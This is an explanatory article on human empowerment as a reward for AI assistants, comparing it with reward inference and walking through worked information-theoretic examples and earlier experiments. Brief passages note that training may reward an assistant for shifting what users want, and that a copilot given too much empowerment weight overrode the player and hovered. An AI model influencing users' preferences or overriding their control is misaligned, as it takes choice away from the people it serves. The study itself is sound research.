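# Human empowerment as a reward for AI assistants, and its link to reward maximisation

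## Helping someone whose goal is unknown

Human empowerment, in artificial intelligence, is a measure of how much a person's actions can influence what happens next. Some researchers use it as a reward for training AI assistants, so that an assistant is rewarded when the person gains influence over the surroundings, whatever the person then does with it. They do this because an assistant, such as a robot or a code-completion program, rarely has a full statement of what its user wants, and the usual remedy, estimating those wants from behaviour, can go wrong. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) contributed a learning algorithm for this approach that works in large environments and a theorem connecting a person's influence with the reward the person obtains.

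*AvE* (Assistance via Empowerment; Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) simulates a person trying to reach a goal on a small grid, with boxes in the way that are too heavy for the person to move. The person heads greedily for the goal. An assistant can push any box one square at a time, and it observes the person and the boxes but not the goal. Myers and colleagues later reused this puzzle with more boxes.

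### The room as a decision process

Researchers describe such a situation as a Markov decision process: a set of situations, a set of possible moves, and the odds of what follows each move, where those odds depend only on the present situation and not on the path that led to it. With two agents, the parts are these:

- The state s is the position of the person and of every box.
- The human action aᴴ is a step in some direction; the assistant action aᴿ is a push on a box.
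- The transition probability P(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) is the chance that the next state is s′ after both have acted.
- The policies πᴴ and πᴿ give the probability that the person, or the assistant, picks each action in each state.
- The reward function R(s) is a number for how good a state is for the person.
- The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later steps count.

The value of a state, V(s), is the total discounted reward expected from it while both agents follow their policies: V(s) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …], where s₀ = s. Suppose that reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, once, and everything else gives 0. With γ = 0.9, the value of a state four steps from the goal is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. If a box forces the person to take a ten-step route instead, the value falls to 0.35, and if boxes trap the person permanently, it is 0. A longer horizon makes the detour matter less.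 With γ = 0.99, the values for the two routes are 0.96 and 0.90. The Q-value, Q(s, aᴴ), is the same expected total with the person's next action fixed as aᴴ, so comparing Q-values shows which action is best.

In reinforcement learning, an agent uses trial and error to find a policy with high expected reward, shifting towards actions that led to high reward. A designer who knew the person's goal could give the assistant the person's own reward and let it learn. If the goal is unknown, the designer can try to estimate the reward or use an intrinsic reward instead, which the agent computes from its own experience rather than from an outside score for a task. For example, a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states keeps a robot exploring when it has no assigned task.

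### Estimating what the person wants

Most work on assistance uses reward inference, in which the assistant estimates what a person wants from their behaviour and then acts on the estimate. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward function that would explain a person's recorded actions. To do this, it has to assume something about how people act when they have a goal. The usual assumption is Boltzmann rationality, under which a person picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β × Q), where Q is the action's value. A higher β means the person picks the better action more reliably. If two actions are worth 1 and 0, a person with β = 1 picks the better one 73% of the time, a person with β = 5 picks it 99% of the time, and a person with β = 0 chooses at random.

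Now suppose the door and the window are on opposite sides of the room, and the person is equally likely to want either one. A step towards the goal is worth 1 and a step away from it is worth 0. If β = 1, one step towards the door raises the assistant's probability that the person wants the door from 50% to 73%, and a second step raises it to 88%. The assistant can then start clearing boxes on the door's side.

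Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of tuning chatbots, applies the same idea to ratings. People compare answers, a model learns a reward that accounts for their choices, and further training pushes the chatbot towards answers that score well.

Plain inverse reinforcement learning treats the person as acting alone. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that this overlooks teaching, since making a cup of coffee efficiently while a robot watches is a poor way to teach it to get coffee. The paper recasts the problem as what later work calls an assistance game. The person and the robot act in the same environment and both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. This gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without any rule requiring them to. The paper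 also proves that the robot can do just as well using only the current state and its probabilities over the possible rewards, which reduces the computation considerably, though it remains heavy.

### When the estimate fails, and when it holds

All of this depends on the model of the person, but some errors in that model are harmless. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives that if the person is noisier than the learner assumes, the only effect is to rescale the inferred reward. If the real β is 1 and the learner assumes 2, every reward is inferred at half its size, so the door and the window keep their order.

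Systematic errors do more damage. In a gridworld example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person who looks at most four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because the larger one is out of view. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality treats this walk as evidence that the nearby reward cannot be much smaller than the distant one.

How wrong the estimate can get depends on how much the model differs from the real person. A standard measure of this difference is the KL divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)), which is zero when two distributions agree and grows when q gives low probability to outcomes that are common under p. If a person steps towards the door 90% of the time and the model predicts 50%, the divergence is 0.53 bits. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) uses it to study how accurate the model has to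 be. When actions are continuous, then for any dataset there is a possible person who differs arbitrarily little from the model but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. However, that person has to deviate at exactly the recorded actions, which is unlikely in practice. Under a further condition (roughly, an action that becomes less appealing as some reward rises does not become more appealing again as that reward rises further), the expected squared error in the reward's parameters is at most a constant times the KL divergence, so a more accurate model lowers the limit on the expected error. Many natural biases meet the condition, though the paper also gives a simple navigation problem that violates it.

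People also learn and change. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider someone who is still finding out what they like, such as a viewer trying out film genres. If the observer can assume only that the viewer's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero, it can work out which choice is best, but no method can guarantee to recover how much the viewer likes the others. The observer can learn more if the viewer is Boltzmann-rational about a steadily improving estimate of what they like. Wishes can also shift without any learning. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists adaptation, drift, reflection and volition among the causes, and a single fixed reward function cannot represent such shifts. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) adds that common training methods that assume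 fixed wishes may reward a system for influencing what its users want. In the room example, this would mean that the assistant gains when the person settles for the nearest corner.

Then there is the goal that the assistant never considered. Du and colleagues put their simulated person at the centre of the grid with a box on each side, and gave the assistant a list of candidate goals. With two candidates, one of them correct, the person reached the goal in all 100 trials. With the true goal missing from the list, success fell to 55%, and with every square in the grid on the list it was 50%. The trouble was that an assistant with a wrong or uncertain estimate sometimes parked a box on the goal itself. The person then waited beside the box, the waiting supplied no new evidence, and the two stayed like that until time ran out at 1,000 steps. (When the person started in a corner behind two boxes,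 the corresponding figures were 92% and 90%, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the layout.)

A robot can pursue the wrong goal even when its list of possible goals is complete and very short. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) have a person and a robot build one of two shapes out of blocks. At one point, placing a block at the side is the only sensible move for the shape the person wants, while for the other shape the side and the top are equally sensible. A robot that assumes a perfectly rational person working alone therefore counts a side placement as twice as likely under the wanted shape. If the robot initially gave that shape a probability of 30%, the placement raises it to 0.6/1.3, or 46%, so the robot still finishes the wrong one. Placing a block on top does not help either, so whenever the starting probability is below one third,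 the person has no move that prevents the wrong structure. Their remedy still uses reward inference, but the robot interprets moves as deliberate signals from someone who expects a helper. In the class of games they study, this settles the goal in a single step.

Better models of people also help in practice. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) scaled assistance games up to house-building in an environment based on the video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Their assistant learns to predict which block belongs at each location and what the person will do next, then plans by searching through simulated continuations. Human players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human expert and 4.0 for the expert. With its help, they also needed significantly fewer actions than when building alone. Part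 of the success came from no longer modelling the player as Boltzmann-rational. A simulated player trained to maximise reward with some randomness predicted real players' moves far worse than one trained to copy them (a cross-entropy of 12.2 against 1.9, where lower is better), and the researchers settled on a model that combines copying with planning.

In conversation, the assistant can also ask the user about their goal. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model assistant that keeps a weighted list of guesses about the user's intent and asks a question only when the expected gain from the answer outweighs the downside of asking. On household planning tasks with simulated users, it satisfied 56–59% of preferences, while an assistant fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44%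 and asked about five times as many questions.

In theory, an assistant can also learn to help someone whose wishes change. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games. The person's preference may differ from round to round, as long as the changes do not depend on how the game has been played. Over many rounds, the pair's average reward approaches at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. However, these algorithms require the assistant to see the reward after each round, which the assistant in the room never does.

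Reward inference therefore works well when the candidate goals include the real one and the model of the person comes from data about people. It also works well when the assistant can easily ask the person what they want. Du and colleagues, who proposed a rival method, judged reward inference the best strategy when the list of goals is small and correct.

### Rewarding influence instead

The rival method, empowerment, doesn't require an estimate of the person's goal. It rewards the assistant when the person's actions have more effect on what happens next. This gives the assistant a reason to clear a path for someone trapped by boxes, even if it doesn't know whether they prefer the door or the window. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) illustrates empowerment with two agents in separate locked rooms, one of whom has a key. The agent with the key has more influence over its future,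 even if it stays where it is.

Two quantities from information theory, entropy and mutual information, can be used to measure influence. Entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), measures uncertainty about X in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and the position of a person equally likely to be on any of four squares has an entropy of 2 bits. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.) Mutual information measures how much learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another, on average. For the person's action A and a later state S, it is I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A), where H(S | A) is the average uncertainty about S that remains once one knows A.

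Suppose the person in the room is equally likely to try to step towards the door or the window, and the outcome is where they are a moment later. If both ways are clear, the outcome has 1 bit of uncertainty beforehand and none once the attempted step is known, so the mutual information between the two is 1 bit. If there are boxes on every side, the person stays put whatever they try, and the mutual information is 0. If the floor is slippery and one step in ten carries the person the wrong way, knowing the attempted step leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. If the assistant shoves the person one way or the other at random, the outcome varies as much as it did with both ways clear, but the person's choice doesn't affect it, so the mutual information is 0.

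The figure of 0.53 also appeared above as a KL divergence because mutual information equals the average KL divergence between the outcomes that follow one particular action and the outcomes over all actions together. Actions have more influence when their outcomes differ more. On the slippery floor, each step gives odds of 90 to 10, while the odds averaged over both possible steps are 50 to 50.

These sums do not refer to a goal. Myers and colleagues need only one structural assumption, that the environment contains identifiable actions by the person, which is weaker than assuming that the actions maximise something. However, the assistant must observe the actions, and the researchers name this as one of the main limitations of their method. For example, a camera over the room may show that the person has not moved, but not that the person tried to step left and was blocked by a box.

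A related proposal, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), does not assume that an AI system can learn people's actual goals, on the grounds that goals change and can't be determined from behaviour. But it still assumes a model of how people behave given each goal they might have. Myers and colleagues do without that model during training, because their algorithm, ESR, learns how much the person's actions matter from the recorded experience of person and assistant together. They use Boltzmann rationality only in their theorem, where they need some account of the person's goals to compare influence with reward.

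## How a person's influence over the future is measured

In the calculations for the room, the person was equally likely to try each step, and only the next moment counted. Without these simplifications, a researcher has to decide whether to measure what a person could do or what the person usually does, and how far ahead to look. Depending on these decisions, the measured influence of someone standing in the same spot with the same moves available can be 2 bits or about a quarter of a bit.

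### The most an agent could do

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed empowerment as an all-purpose aim for artificial agents in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. Designers were writing a new utility function (a formula for scoring situations) for every task, and the researchers wanted one that would suit any agent in any environment. They drew on cases where options are useful before one knows what to do with them, such as having money or having many possible moves in the board game Othello. But counting an agent's actions is not enough to measure its influence, because a hundred actions that all lead to the same result give it no control.

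Their measure comes from the theory of communication. A channel turns an input X into an output Y with probability p(y | x), as a noisy telephone line does with speech. The mutual information I(X; Y) depends both on the channel and on how often the sender uses each input. Channel capacity depends on the channel alone, because it assumes the best possible use of the inputs:

C = max over p(x) of I(X; Y)

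Klyubin and colleagues treat a sequence of n actions as the input to a channel, and what the agent's sensors read n steps later as the output. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, which is the maximum mutual information between input and output. In a deterministic world, the actions determine the outcome, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the outcome. That entropy is largest when every reachable outcome is equally likely, and it then equals the logarithm of the number of reachable outcomes. On an endless grid where the agent can stay put or step in four directions, it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 squares in n steps, which is 5 squares after one step (2.32 bits), 13 after two (3.70 bits) and 61 after five (5.93 bits).

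The researchers then put a box on the grid. Near a box that the agent could not move, five-step empowerment fell as low as 5.86 bits, which corresponds to 58 reachable squares instead of 61, because the box blocked some routes. Near a box that the agent could push, empowerment rose as high as 7.79 bits. The agent could reach no more squares than before, but empowerment rose because it could produce about 220 different combinations of its own position and the box's. When the agent had no sensor for the box, the pushable box did not change its empowerment.

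Empowerment therefore depends on what counts as an outcome. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's *Empowerment*, another paper from 2005, gives the example of turning a page with the left or right hand. The two actions have the same outcome if only the visible page counts, but different outcomes if the agent also feels which hand is moving. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, the outcome is the full state of the environment, so a person's influence over where a box is counts even if the person doesn't care about its location.

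### What a person actually does

Capacity is calculated as if the agent chose its actions in whatever way makes the outcome most informative. People with a goal don't behave like that. Capdepuy's doctoral thesis, *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (2010), distinguishes the information an agent could send into its surroundings through its actions from the information it actually sends. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) calls these potential empowerment and effective empowerment, and illustrates the difference with a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. An agent that maximises potential empowerment climbs to the top, where many routes are open to it, while an agent that maximises effective empowerment goes down a different side on different occasions.

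Suppose that the person in the room can step onto any of four neighbouring squares, and that every step succeeds. There are four distinct outcomes, so potential empowerment over one step is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If boxes block two of the moves and the person chooses between the remaining two, it is 1 bit. (If the person can also push in vain against a box, staying put is a third distinct outcome, and the figure is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.)

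Now suppose that all four moves are free again, but the person is heading for the door. They take the step towards it 97% of the time and each of the other steps 1% of the time. Potential empowerment is still 2 bits, since nothing about the room has changed. Effective empowerment is the entropy of the outcomes that the person really produces:

0.97 × log₂(1/0.97) + 3 × 0.01 × log₂(1/0.01) ≈ 0.04 + 0.20 = 0.24 bits

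The figure would be zero if the person always stepped towards the door. A low figure means that someone who already knows the person's habits learns very little by watching one more step, not that the person is helpless.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) makes the same point in general terms. Someone who pursues a known goal and always responds to a situation in the same way generates no information through their actions. The paper calls pursuing a goal and maximising such information "opposite activities", because maximising information needs randomness, which pursuing a goal avoids. When the goal is unknown, however, the actions do generate information. If four people want four different squares and each walks straight to their own, an observer who doesn't know which of them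 is in the room has to allow for four equally likely steps, each with a different outcome. This gives 2 bits, the full potential. Myers and colleagues average over possible goals in this way in their theorem relating influence to reward.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared the influence a person could exercise with the influence they did exercise in 50,000 randomly generated one-step situations, each with eight actions and five possible outcomes. Every outcome was equally likely to be the goal, and the simulated person always took the best action for it. On average, the person could have exercised 0.585 bits of influence and did exercise 0.497 bits, or 85%. But when the researchers used each measure to choose the best of 50 situations in the same environment, the choices matched only 57.8% of the time. An assistant that steers a person towards good situations would therefore often steer differently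 depending on which measure it used.

Myers and colleagues chose effective empowerment, partly for practical reasons. Calculating potential empowerment requires searching over every way the person might behave, and with five actions there are 3,125 possible sequences of five steps and nearly ten million of ten. An assistant working with a real person also sees only what that person actually does. In October 2026, Ji and colleagues knew of no earlier method that maximises potential empowerment in large, continuous environments.

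Myers and colleagues also argue that effective empowerment favours the states a person wants to reach, rather than all states. The example partly supports this. Effective empowerment falls from 0.24 to 0.22 bits if boxes block two steps that the person hardly ever takes, but to 0.16 bits if they block the favoured step and one other. Potential empowerment falls to 1.58 bits in both cases, so only the effective version gives extra weight to the route that the person uses. However, a single box that blocks the favoured step changes neither figure, because staying put becomes the usual outcome and is just as distinct from the others as the step towards the door was. One step is too short to distinguish a person who is standing still by choice from one who is stuck.

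### Influence added up over time

Myers and colleagues look further ahead by measuring influence over a future state, s⁺, at a random time. The person and the assistant carry on as usual, and after each step the process stops with probability 1 − γ. The state in which it stops is s⁺. With γ = 0.9, the chance of stopping after the first step is 10%, after the second 9% and after the third 8.1%. The process stops after ten steps on average, but about one time in eight it runs for more than twenty. With γ = 0.99, the average is a hundred steps. The number of steps follows a geometric distribution, which has the advantage over a fixed horizon of n steps that both near and distant consequences count, with near ones counting more.

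The distribution of s⁺ matches the way reinforcement learning discounts reward. The probability that s⁺ is a given state equals the share of discounted future time that the person and the assistant spend in that state. The average reward at s⁺ is therefore 1 − γ times the discounted reward that the person will collect from the next step onwards. A person who influences s⁺ is influencing the same distribution that determines how much reward they get.

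The influence of the person's action at time t is I(aₜᴴ; s⁺ | sₜ), which is the average value of

log [ P(s⁺ | sₜ, aₜᴴ) / P(s⁺ | sₜ) ]

The ratio divides the probability of a future state once the action is known by its probability beforehand. If a step to the left doubles the chance that the person will later be at the window, the logarithm for that outcome is 1 bit, and the average weights it by how often that action and outcome occur together. Both probabilities must take the current state as given. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, considers an agent that always turns left in one room and right in another. Its actions correlate closely with its location, but it always does the same thing in each room, so its choices have almost no influence there.

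The assistant's objective adds up the influence over all time steps:

effective empowerment = E[ I(a₀ᴴ; s⁺ | s₀) + γ I(a₁ᴴ; s⁺ | s₁) + γ² I(a₂ᴴ; s⁺ | s₂) + … ]

This sum has the same form as the value V(s), with influence in place of reward, so ordinary reinforcement learning can maximise it. Maximising it also makes the assistant plan ahead. Suppose the person has 1 bit of influence per step. The assistant can push away a nearby box, which immediately and permanently raises this to 1.5 bits, or it can spend two steps fetching a box out of a doorway, after which the person has 2 bits per step. With γ = 0.9, pushing the nearby box gives a total of 1.5/(1 − 0.9) = 15 bits. Clearing the doorway gives 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 2/(1 − 0.9), or about 18 bits, so the assistant clears the doorway. An assistant that considered only the present step would push the nearby box.

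Myers and colleagues tested a short-sighted assistant by setting the discount factor in its learning rule to 0, so that it took whichever action was most empowering at that moment. It did far worse than the standard version, which had a discount factor of 0.9.

The objective measures the person's influence through one action at a time. The person then behaves as usual and can undo the action. Someone who steps left by accident on an open floor will probably step back, so the mistake makes little difference ten steps later, but stepping through a door that locks behind them has a lasting effect. Looking further ahead therefore increases the measured influence of some actions and reduces that of others. Ji and colleagues partly avoid this by measuring the influence of a "skill", a way of behaving that the agent picks at the start and keeps to while reacting to events. Klyubin and colleagues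 used sequences of actions that the agent fixes in advance. All three versions use the same formula but can give different values for the same room.

### Actions as points in a space of futures

Influence also has a geometric interpretation. Suppose the person can end up in only three places: at the door, at the window or in the middle of the room. Any set of odds over these places is a point in a triangle, with certainty about one place at each corner and equal odds at the centre. Given the current state and the policies of both agents, each action the person might take leads to some odds for s⁺, so each action is also a point in the triangle. If boxes make every action futile, all the points coincide. When the assistant clears the way to the door, the point for stepping towards the door moves closer to the door's corner, and the points spread out.

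By varying how often they take each action, the person can produce any odds within the shape whose corners are these points. With more than three states, the triangle becomes a higher-dimensional figure and the shape inside it is a polytope, which is a polygon generalised to any number of dimensions. Myers and colleagues describe their objective as making this polytope larger.

Mutual information measures the spread of the points, since it is their average KL divergence from their mean, with each point weighted by how often the person takes the corresponding action. The 2024 paper mistakenly equates mutual information with the divergence of the *furthest* point, which is true only when the person chooses actions in the proportions that reach capacity.

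The person heading for the door shows how large the gap can be. Each step leads to one square for certain, so the divergence of its point from the average is log₂(1/p), where p is how often the person takes that step. This is 0.04 bits for the favoured step and 6.6 bits for each of the others. The weighted average is 0.24 bits, the same as before, but the largest divergence is 6.6 bits, which exceeds the capacity of 2 bits. If the person took each step 25% of the time, all four divergences would be 2 bits, and their average would equal the capacity.

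The distances agree at capacity because taking an action slightly more often increases the mutual information if that action's point is further out than the average distance. The person reaches capacity only when no such action is left. All the actions in use are then equally far from the average, and any unused ones are no further. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) gives the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which works by the same principle, as a standard way to compute capacity when outcomes are noisy. The algorithm multiplies each action's probability by 2 raised to the power of that action's divergence, rescales the results to add up to 1, and repeats. Here 0.97 × 2^0.044 and 0.01 × 2^6.64 both come to 1, so a single round changes the probabilities from 97% and 1% to 25% for every step.

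Ji and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the 2024 paper, give the accurate version. They prove that potential empowerment is the radius of the smallest "ball", with distance measured by KL divergence, that contains every distribution of future states the agent can produce. The skills that achieve it all lie on the surface of the ball. (This is the basis for their claim that states with high potential empowerment are central ones.)

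The slip does not affect the 2024 algorithm, which estimates the average rather than the maximum. But it makes the picture of a growing polytope less reliable, because a larger polytope need not mean higher effective empowerment. If the person is given a fifth exit that they never use, the polytope gains a corner and potential empowerment rises to log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, but effective empowerment stays at 0.24 bits.

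### Varied futures and predictable consequences

What does an assistant have to do to score well on this measure? The answer lies in the two entropies that make up mutual information:

I(aᴴ; s⁺ | s) = H(s⁺ | s) − H(s⁺ | s, aᴴ)

The first is high when many different futures are likely, and the second is low when actions have predictable consequences. The table gives both for a single step in the room with four neighbouring squares. On the slippery floor, one step in ten lands the person on one of the other three squares at random.

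| Situation | Variety of outcomes (bits) | Left unpredictable (bits) | Influence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four free steps, each taken equally often | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| The same on a slippery floor | 2.00 | 0.63 | 1.37 |
| The assistant puts the person on a random square | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Boxes on all four sides | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four free steps, one of them taken 97% of the time | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |

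Variety rewards an assistant for opening routes and removing obstacles. If it were the whole reward, an assistant that throws the person about at random would score as highly as one that leaves the person free to choose among four steps. Subtracting the unpredictable part prevents this. It also gives the assistant a reason to be steady, since pushing boxes around erratically makes the results of the person's own actions harder to foresee. In a deterministic world the subtracted term is zero, so only variety matters. Belikov points out that this variety can be quite local, because an agent can score highly by staying in a small area where it has many states to switch between.

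Capdepuy discusses the two kinds of world in which an agent has no influence. In one, every action leads to the same result, as for the boxed-in person. In the other, the result is random whatever the agent does, as for the person whom the assistant moves at random. In either world, all strategies do equally well at any given task. Zero influence is therefore a bad sign whatever the person wants, provided that it is caused by their surroundings and not by their own habits.

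The same quantity also splits the other way round:

I(aᴴ; s⁺ | s) = H(aᴴ | s) − H(aᴴ | s, s⁺)

Here the first term is the variety of the person's actions, and the second is how uncertain an observer would still be about the action after seeing its result. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) similarly describes empowerment as varied actions that stay reliably tied to what the agent observes afterwards. Since the second term cannot be negative, the person's effective influence in a given state cannot exceed the variety of their actions there. If they take one step 97% of the time, the assistant cannot raise the influence of that choice above 0.24 bits, however it arranges the boxes. The assistant can then increase its reward only by helping the person reach states where they act in more varied ways, or by getting them to behave differently where they are.

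## Earlier assistants rewarded for the options of others

Empowerment began as a drive that an agent pursues for itself. Of the states it could move to next, the agent chooses the one with the highest potential empowerment. This makes a simulated rider keep a bicycle upright, because a fallen bicycle leaves the rider with little control. Researchers adapted the same calculation for assistants, which choose their own moves but score them by what someone else could do afterwards.

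### A companion in a dungeon

Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, wanted a computer-controlled companion for video games that would stay useful when the game's rules changed. Their companion combines three channel capacities. The player's empowerment runs from the player's actions to what the player later perceives, and the companion's own empowerment is defined in the same way. "Transfer" empowerment runs from the companion's actions to what the player later perceives, so it is high when the companion is in a position to affect the player's situation. Before each move, the companion predicts how the player and the enemies might respond and picks the action with the highest expected value of

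0.5 × player's empowerment + 0.3 × transfer empowerment + 0.2 × companion's empowerment

The researchers tried this in a small dungeon game in which everyone takes turns to step, shoot or wait. A dead player has no influence, so the companion shot an enemy that was about to kill the player. It also followed the player through a narrow corridor. Its own empowerment would have kept it in the middle of the first room, where it had more squares to move to, but the transfer term outweighed this. When enemies threatened both of them, the companion saved itself first if the player would only be wounded, and sacrificed itself if the player would otherwise die.

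The researchers changed the formula in two ways. In many games a wounded character acts as well as a healthy one until its health reaches zero, so a companion that looks two actions ahead gains nothing by preventing a minor injury. The researchers therefore had the companion assume that a character's actions fail more often as its health falls. The companion also avoided standing in front of the player because it could not rule out being shot, so they made it ignore any player action that would probably kill it.

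The evidence is qualitative. The researchers designed the scenarios, found the weights by experiment and described what the companion did. They left testing whether people enjoy playing with it to later work. A follow-up, *New And Surprising Ways To Be Mean* (2018), states that the method should work when progress towards the player's goal brings more options and influence, as when a player collects weapons or resources. The paper also turns characters into enemies by having them minimise the player's empowerment.

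### A replacement for Asimov's laws

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, applied a similar set of three quantities to robots. The three laws, from Isaac Asimov's science fiction, require a robot to avoid harming people or letting them come to harm, to obey people, and to protect itself, in that order of priority. Robots can't reliably interpret a word like "harm", so Salge and Polani proposed replacing each law with a quantity that can be measured. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment has a reason to protect the person, and one that maximises its own has a reason to stay in working order.

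They replaced obedience with transfer empowerment from the person's actions to what the robot perceives, the opposite direction to the game companion's. A robot rewarded for its influence over a person might take control away from them, because control over a shared object is limited, and if the robot has all of it, the person has none. Rewarding the robot for the person's influence over it instead gives it a reason to respond consistently, so that the person can learn to direct it. In one simulation, the robot copied the person's movements whenever it could see them, which in effect let the person steer it.

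Another simulation put a person in front of a laser beam that blocked their way but could not harm the robot. The person's empowerment was highest when the robot stood in the beam, because the person could then walk past, and low when the robot stood right beside the person and got in their way. The results show how good each robot position would be. No robot had to learn anything, because the simulation already contained the person's possible actions and their effects.

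Salge and Polani also argue that a strict order of priority among the three quantities would not work, because the robot could almost always find some tiny gain in human empowerment and would never get to the other two. They conjecture that human empowerment might be enough by itself if the robot looked far enough ahead, since a broken or unresponsive robot leaves the person with fewer options later. But empowerment is hard to compute over a long horizon. With a short one, a robot could catch someone about to fall into a pit but would miss the benefit of restrictions that help only in the long run, such as environmental laws.

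### Random futures as a measure of control

AvE tested the idea with real users. Du and colleagues give the assistant the reward

R = R_original + c × (the person's empowerment)

where R_original covers general requirements, such as avoiding collisions, and c sets the weight of empowerment. They illustrate the second term with a robot that operates four doors. One door is too small for the person, and another leads to a place that the person can already reach through a third. Opening those two adds nothing, so the robot has a reason to open only the doors that lead somewhere new.

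To estimate empowerment on the grid with boxes, the assistant simulates 1,000 random futures from the current state and takes the logarithm of the number of distinct arrangements of person and boxes in which they end. It assumes that the person can step onto any free neighbouring square, and it needs no list of goals. In a continuous environment, almost every future ends in a slightly different state, so counting them is meaningless. AvE then uses a simpler proxy:

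1. Start a simulation from the current state.
2. Run it forward for a fixed number of steps with random actions, and record the final state.
3. Repeat this several times and calculate the variance of the final states.
4. Use that variance in place of empowerment in the reward.

Variance measures how far apart the outcomes are, not how many the person can choose between. If a person can end up 5 metres to the left or 5 metres to the right, the variance is 25 and the choice is worth 1 bit. If they can end up at any of four points in a row, spaced 1 metre apart, the variance is 1.25 but the choice is worth 2 bits. The proxy also doesn't subtract the variation that the person's actions don't explain, so random disturbances raise the score. Du and colleagues accept this because they assume that noise is small and similar everywhere. The *Meta Review* (2020) from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference,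 recommended accepting the paper but listed this assumption and the simplicity of the test environments as clear limitations.

The grid experiment compared both versions with the assistants that infer the goal when the person was boxed in, either in a corner or in the centre. Each entry gives the success rate over 100 trials and the average number of steps in the successful ones.

| Assistant | Person in a corner | Person in the centre |
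|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100%, 4.10 steps | 100%, 1.91 steps |
| Infers it from two candidates, one correct | 100%, 4.35 | 100%, 2.57 |
| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 92%, 4.51 | 55%, 3.30 |
| Infers it, with every square a candidate | 90%, 4.35 | 50%, 2.27 |
| Empowerment, counting distinct outcomes | 100%, 5.24 | 100%, 4.80 |
| Empowerment, variance proxy | 99%, 8.79 | 100%, 6.71 |

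In the centre, the person took nearly twice as long with the empowerment assistant as with one that inferred the goal from a short, correct list, but never got stuck. The step counts make the assistants that failed look better than they were, because they leave out every trial in which the person was still waiting after 1,000 steps. Du and colleagues point out that the two approaches could be combined. When a mistaken assistant has put a box on the goal and the person is standing next to it, moving the box away increases the person's empowerment, so switching to empowerment would free them.

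### Sharing the controls with people

For their study with people, Du and colleagues used Lunar Lander, a difficult game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A learned copilot could override the player's commands. It could not see the flags, but it received the player's last 20 commands as input and a reward for landing in the right place. One version also received the variance bonus, calculated from ten random futures at each state, with c = 0.001. The study therefore compared a copilot trained on the task with the same copilot given an empowerment bonus, and did not test empowerment as the only reward.

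The researchers first tried simulated pilots with different faults. One pilot, which chose a wrong action 30% of the time, landed successfully in 11.6% of attempts alone, 8.5% with a copilot that lacked the bonus, and 30.7% with a copilot that had it. For another pilot, which usually repeated its previous action, the bonus made little difference (37.3% against 38.4%).

Twenty people then played 50 rounds with each copilot, without knowing how the two differed. They landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it (p < 0.0001). They agreed more strongly that the copilot made parts of the task easier when it had the bonus (6.4 against 5.55 on a seven-point scale). They also rated their control higher (4.7 against 3.6), but that difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions asked.

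Participants' comments suggest that the bonus helped because the copilot slowed and steadied the craft, so most players could steer it to the flags, though they lost some command of the side thrusters. But person and copilot were flying the same craft, so the random futures measured how controllable it was for the two together. The result is good evidence that a steadier craft helps people land, but weaker evidence that the copilot increased the player's own influence. When the researchers set c too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, sometimes preventing a landing.

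### Counting the states another agent can reach

AvE needs a simulator that it can start from any state, and it needs to know which actions are open to the person. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, removed both requirements by measuring "choice", which depends only on the states that follow. They define three versions for the agent being helped, which they call the leader:

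- Discrete choice is the number of states in which the leader could be after n steps.
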